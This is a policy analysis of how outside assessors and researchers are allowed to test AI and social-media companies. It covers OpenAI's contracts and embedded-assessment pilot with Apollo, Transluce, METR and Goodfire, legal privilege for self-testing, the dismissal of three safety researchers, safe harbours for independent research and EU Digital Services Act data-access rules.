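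The filing doesn't prove that fear of lawsuits ended the project. The evidence that legal risk affected other research at Meta is more direct. In October 2025, a judge in Washington, D.C., ruled that the company could not keep certain exchanges with its lawyers confidential. The lawyers had advised researchers to "block" or "limit" parts of their work on harm to teenagers, and the judge found that the aim was to reduce Meta's liability. Meta called these routine legal discussions and said that nobody had deleted any findings.

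A company's test results can be used against it in court even when the test works as intended. Meta says it held back a chatbot for young people because of its red team's report, yet New Mexico's lawyers used the same report against it. An executive could conclude that it is safer not to run such tests, although a court may also blame a company for failing to look for a foreseeable harm.

American credit law offers a possible compromise. Lenders sometimes test themselves for discrimination, for example by sending people of different races to ask about the same loan. Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, neither regulators nor rejected applicants can use the results of these voluntary tests to prove that the lender violated the Act. The lender keeps this protection only if it corrects any likely violation the test finds. Regulators and applicants can still use ordinary loan records to prove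 discrimination.

A similar rule could protect a developer that tests a chatbot for bias, reports the result to a regulator and fixes the fault. It would need strict limits, since a broad privilege would have kept Project Mercury secret. The protection could lapse if the company kept selling the product unchanged, and it should never cover complaints or records of actual injuries.

### What companies allow assessors to publish

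OpenAI published extracts from its contracts with outside assessors in November 2025. The contracts required assessors to get written approval before publishing their work. Confidential information included the output of any unreleased model and the terms of the contract itself. OpenAI says it reviews reports for confidentiality and factual accuracy. It offers to pay all its assessors, though some decline, and says payment never depends on the results.

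METR evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol under a standard non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal teams had to approve its June 2026 report. METR had an informal understanding that the review would cover only confidential information, and says the review did not lead it to change any conclusions or the tone. But OpenAI had a legal right to block conclusions about risk that depended on non-public information, so METR warned readers not to treat the evaluation as "robust formal oversight".

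METR considered the arrangement an excellent step forward, and it is reasonable for a developer to check that a report doesn't accidentally reveal a secret. But an assessor most needs protection after a finding that could seriously damage the company, and an informal understanding is weakest then. Confidentiality is also a weak reason for involving a communications team, whose usual job is to protect a company's reputation.

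In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that outside evaluators should be able to publish their main findings "without editorial control". OpenAI promised "editorial independence" days later. Two people told Reuters that both companies privately sought strict control over publication until at least 5 October. By 8 October, Anthropic's talks with some evaluators seemed to have progressed.

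Stan reports that both companies disputed parts of this account. Anthropic said evaluators it had worked with before choose their own methods and decide what to publish, but it reserves the right to check and approve reports from new firms until they are familiar with its models. OpenAI denied seeking a veto over entire reports. It said that it usually removes only secret details and that evaluators can tell readers when it has made large cuts. Reuters also saw a contract stating that laboratories already using it let review firms publish confidential details without the company's consent.

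The two sources are anonymous, but Anthropic confirmed in its reply that it sometimes controls publication. A new firm may well make more technical mistakes than an established evaluator, and the AI company should be able to point them out. The new firm is also likely to need the work more, so it may find it harder to resist pressure to soften a conclusion. A right to correct errors would deal with the technical mistakes without giving the company power over the whole report.

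### OpenAI's embedded assessors

An embedded evaluator works inside a company, with access to staff, records and unreleased models. In September 2026, Anthropic named its first, Faculty, which is owned by the consultancy Accenture. On 16 November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced a pilot with Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. Their agreements with OpenAI are the most detailed public example so far of the terms for embedded evaluators.

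OpenAI may ask Apollo to redact confidential information, even if it supports Apollo's conclusions, but can't do so simply because a finding is unfavourable. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes these terms, which also let Apollo explain how the redactions affect its conclusions. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes similar terms, but Transluce also can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. A committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will receive the full report, but the public may not learn about a serious fault in a model that OpenAI never releases.

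Apollo can't publish what employees say in interviews unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm a statement, Apollo can disclose the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions. This rule helps prevent an assessor from publishing one employee's mistaken remark as fact, but it also means that an employee's account of a problem may stay private if no document supports it.

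**Conflicts of interest.** OpenAI must approve Transluce's embedded staff and can screen them for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest. Its rules for the pilot also include conflict disclosure and cooling-off periods, which typically restrict moves straight into related work elsewhere. Transluce is taking no payment, but OpenAI covers computing costs and provides equipment and workspace. Goodfire works mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, and Mowshowitz thinks this looks more like contract work than independent assessment.

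If Transluce disagrees with OpenAI about access or redactions, it first approaches its contact at the company. It can then go to executives and the board's Safety and Security Committee, or raise a concern with the committee directly. Assessors can therefore get around a hostile manager, but nobody outside OpenAI can overrule the company. OpenAI also decides whether to grant requests for more access. Transluce will publish what it asked for and what OpenAI refused, so OpenAI will at least face public scrutiny for any refusal.

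Six Apollo Research staff will work at OpenAI for four months. Apollo's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes Apollo's right to explain the limits of its work publicly as an essential part of the agreement. Without that explanation, a reader might take "we found no problem" to mean that the assessor had looked everywhere.

Critics compare these terms with the September promise by Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, that independent evaluators would have "employee-like access". Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026) that the assessors had very narrow access and that only two of the four groups seemed free to talk to employees. None could read the company's internal Slack messages. If an employee OpenAI has not approved in advance contacts Apollo's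 team, Apollo must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation.

OpenAI replied that no standards yet exist for embedded assessments and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. Assessors can ask to speak to other employees, and they have a process for getting official statements about things they learn informally. Transluce agrees that its access is not comparable to an employee's, but it calls the pilot a first step and plans a fuller assessment in early 2027.

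OpenAI has a fair reason not to open all of its Slack, where employees discuss customers, pay and their private lives. An assessor could instead search the channels on a particular product. The restriction on interviews is harder to defend, because a company that approves the interviewees can leave out someone who objected to a launch. Mowshowitz welcomes the pilot, since nobody forced OpenAI to run it, but concludes that it falls short of Altman's promise.

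### Whether anyone is assessing social impact

OpenAI says the four assessments focus on alignment, meaning whether models do what their developers intend, and on safeguards during training and internal use. None is designed to measure a product's effects on people. Transluce will examine how OpenAI tests models for manipulation, but not what happens to users.

OpenAI's wider guidance on outside testing, *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026), has the same gap. It sorts the claims evaluators usually test into three groups: what a model can do, how well its safeguards work, and how models compare. Separate advisory groups, including a council of experts and a network of physicians, cover users' mental health and well-being. Advisers may help a company ask better questions, but they are not independent assessors with a right to see the data and publish their findings.

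OpenAI's work with academics on education is the closest it comes to outside assessment of a social effect. *New tools for understanding AI and learning outcomes*, from the SCALE Initiative, a Stanford University research group, describes measures for studying how AI affects students over time. Axios' *OpenAI tests ChatGPT's human learning impact* (2026) notes that earlier studies had found some short-term gains from AI tutoring but revealed little about lasting effects. The new research could fill this important gap, but students already use ChatGPT, and there is no sign that a poor result would delay the next version.

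Social media research provides a more useful model. The experiment in which people left Facebook and Instagram before the 2020 election was part of a larger project by Meta and 17 outside academics. The academics took no money from Meta, publicly registered their plans in advance and had final control over the content of the papers. Meta could object to publication only on legal or privacy grounds. Its employees handled the raw data, which protected users but made the academics dependent on Meta's staff.

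Michael Wagner, an independent observer of the project, judged the research rigorous but called the arrangement "independence by permission". Meta decided whether the project would happen, and its staff knew far better than the academics what data existed. A chatbot developer could offer researchers the same publication rights before a release and add the right to request new data. For the public to learn about problems the company preferred not to study, an outside body would still have to choose some of the questions.

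### The researchers OpenAI dismissed

Even good rules for outside access depend on employees being willing to use them. On 9 October 2026, OpenAI said it had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for a "breach of trust". It said an investigation had found that they broke its policies on handling sensitive information. According to NPR, Korbak had been the technical contact for two outside evaluators who investigated the attack on Hugging Face.

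The three dispute OpenAI's account and accuse the company of putting its own interests before safety, according to the Associated Press's *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). Korbak said that talking to METR was his job and that he was told the problem was how he had communicated with it. In a letter, the three said they feared the company's messages about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement about safety. OpenAI said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

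Without the investigation's findings, an outsider can't tell whether the researchers disclosed something they should have kept private. A company must be able to punish a serious breach, and working with an assessor doesn't give an employee permission to share everything. But employees who are unsure of the rules may now tell assessors as little as possible. A company could reduce this risk by writing down what staff may share and protecting anyone who makes an honest mistake. Before dismissing an employee over dealings with an assessor, it could have someone outside the chain of command review the evidence.

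### Protection for researchers without an invitation

Many independent researchers test the public product without negotiating terms with the developer. Longpre and colleagues found that leading companies' terms of service prohibited research into most sensitive flaws, and that some researchers had lost their accounts without warning or a chance to appeal. Others avoided controversial subjects or shared their findings only with friends. Companies run special access programmes, but researchers with personal connections seem to have a better chance of getting in.

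The paper proposes that developers offer two kinds of "safe harbour", meaning protection for people who follow agreed rules. Under a legal safe harbour, a company promises not to sue researchers who act in good faith and report flaws responsibly. Under a technical safe harbour, it also promises not to suspend their accounts for doing the research.

A company can't always tell a researcher from a criminal, since both may ask a chatbot for instructions on making a weapon. Longpre and colleagues therefore suggest letting trusted universities or non-profits vouch for researchers' accounts. Alternatively, a company could give researchers a transparent way to appeal suspensions. Either measure would be a modest burden for a large developer and wouldn't require it to reveal how its model works.

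Existing legal protection for outside testers is narrower than a full safe harbour. In 2022, the US Department of Justice said that prosecutors should not charge people for good-faith security research, but companies can still sue researchers or close their accounts. The policy also concerns security flaws, so it might not protect someone who tests whether a chatbot gives worse medical advice to Black patients. Even a full safe harbour would mostly protect black-box tests of products already on sale.

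The European Union goes further by giving some researchers a right to data. Article 40 of its Digital Services Act lets them request non-public data from online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. They must be studying systemic risks, such as harm to minors, or the measures companies take to reduce those risks. They must also belong to a research organisation, be independent of commercial interests, disclose their funding, protect the data and publish their results free of charge. The detailed procedure has applied since October 2025.

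A national regulator, not the platform, decides whether a researcher qualifies. The platform has 15 days to object that it doesn't have the data, or that sharing it would seriously endanger security or trade secrets. If it objects, it must propose another way to provide what the researcher needs, and the regulator decides. The law also gives researchers access to data that is already public. In December 2025 the European Commission fined the social network X €120 million, partly for obstructing that access.

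These rules address several obstacles to outside testing, since a company can raise a real concern about secrets or privacy but doesn't decide whether its own objection is valid. They are less useful before a release. A researcher could use them to study how Instagram's recommendations affected teenagers last year, but not to test a chatbot that Meta plans to launch next month. The rules also cover a chatbot only if it is part of a large platform or search engine, or if the Commission designates it as one.
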